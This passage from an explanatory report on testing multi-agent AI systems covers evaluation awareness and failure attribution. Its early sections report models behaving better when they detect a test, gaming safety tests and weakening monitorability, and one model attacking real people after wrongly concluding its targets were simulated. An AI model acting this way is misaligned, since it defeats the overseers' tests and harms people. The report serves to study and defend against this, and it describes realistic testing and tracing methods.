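Tests of the whole system also assume that agents behave as they would in real work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. If monitors become less reliable in use, tests before use matter more, but a model may behave well in a test only because it detects signs that it is being tested.

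In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single test environment, but a company that tested both models only with the line would greatly overestimate how honest Fable 5.2 is without it.

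Agents can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and false descriptions of the test's purpose moved performance substantially in opposite directions. A tester therefore can't correct for an agent's suspicion that it is being tested just by assuming that its real behaviour is worse.

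The amount of suspicion a model shows about being tested also doesn't reveal how that suspicion affects its behaviour. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Choosing another developer's model may not avoid the problem. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

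A bad test result still counts when the model believed that nothing in the test was real. During one of AISI's own security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure.

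Testers can measure some of an orchestrator's checks without relying on the agents' behaviour, which limits the damage when agents behave differently under test. A permission limit blocks the same actions whether or not the agent detects a test. Testers can run a classifier on recorded actions from real jobs with a few dangerous ones inserted, though the classifier is also a model and might detect something artificial about the inserted actions.

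The attack success rate of the whole system is more likely to be distorted if the agents recognise that they are being tested. The tester can repeat the jobs with and without a statement that they are tests, as peralice did, and treat a large difference in the results as a warning. Realistic data also helps, such as a full copy of the company's database instead of ten customers with invented names. The company can also compare the test results with what its monitors find in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of fixed tests, simulated deployment, monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

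### Tracing a failure to an agent

When a test job ends in harm, the tester needs to know which agent caused it. Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Agent accuracy is how often a method names the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it finds the exact step.

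Much of the recent work uses the Who&When benchmark. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 agent teams, and people have marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The simplest method gives a language model the whole log and asks what caused the failure. Other methods have the model read the log one step at a time, or repeatedly narrow the search to half of what remains.

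Finding the step that caused a failure remains much harder than naming the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower step accuracy than agent accuracy for every method it compares, including its own. Some gap is unavoidable. In a log of 40 steps shared equally by four agents, a random guess names the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2.5%. *DCFA* (2026) says that existing methods get worse as logs get longer. Long logs are also where people most need help, because tracing by hand becomes impractical for long runs, as Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*.

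Speed has improved more clearly. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) describes a small model that finds the decisive step more accurately than the language-model methods it was compared with, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. That could make it practical to trace every failed test job.

Testers can also use planted faults to test the tracing method, because they already know where each fault is. The method must not receive any data that gives the location away, so *BLADE* (2026) removes the labels that mark where a fault was planted. It also withholds the correct result of the task, which nobody would have after a real failure.

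A correct trace may not identify the check that needs fixing. Suppose 37 customers can't sign in to the new website. The decisive error may be the database subagent's failure to deal with the rejected records. But a designer also needs to know why the row count, the verifier and the orchestrator all failed to catch the incomplete copy, so the harness should log every check's result along with the agents' actions.

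Blaming the wrong agent for a failure can cause further damage. On Shaikh and colleagues' platform, a failed test used to reopen every component that was registered for the scenario, whether or not it had caused the failure. In one case, a fault in two components led agents to rework five, and three of those agents broke working code. The platform now records a series of checkpoints and looks for the first one that is missing. It doesn't rule out any component on ambiguous evidence. An orchestrator that automatically sends failed work back for repair should likewise let a subagent change finished work only when the log connects that work to the failure.
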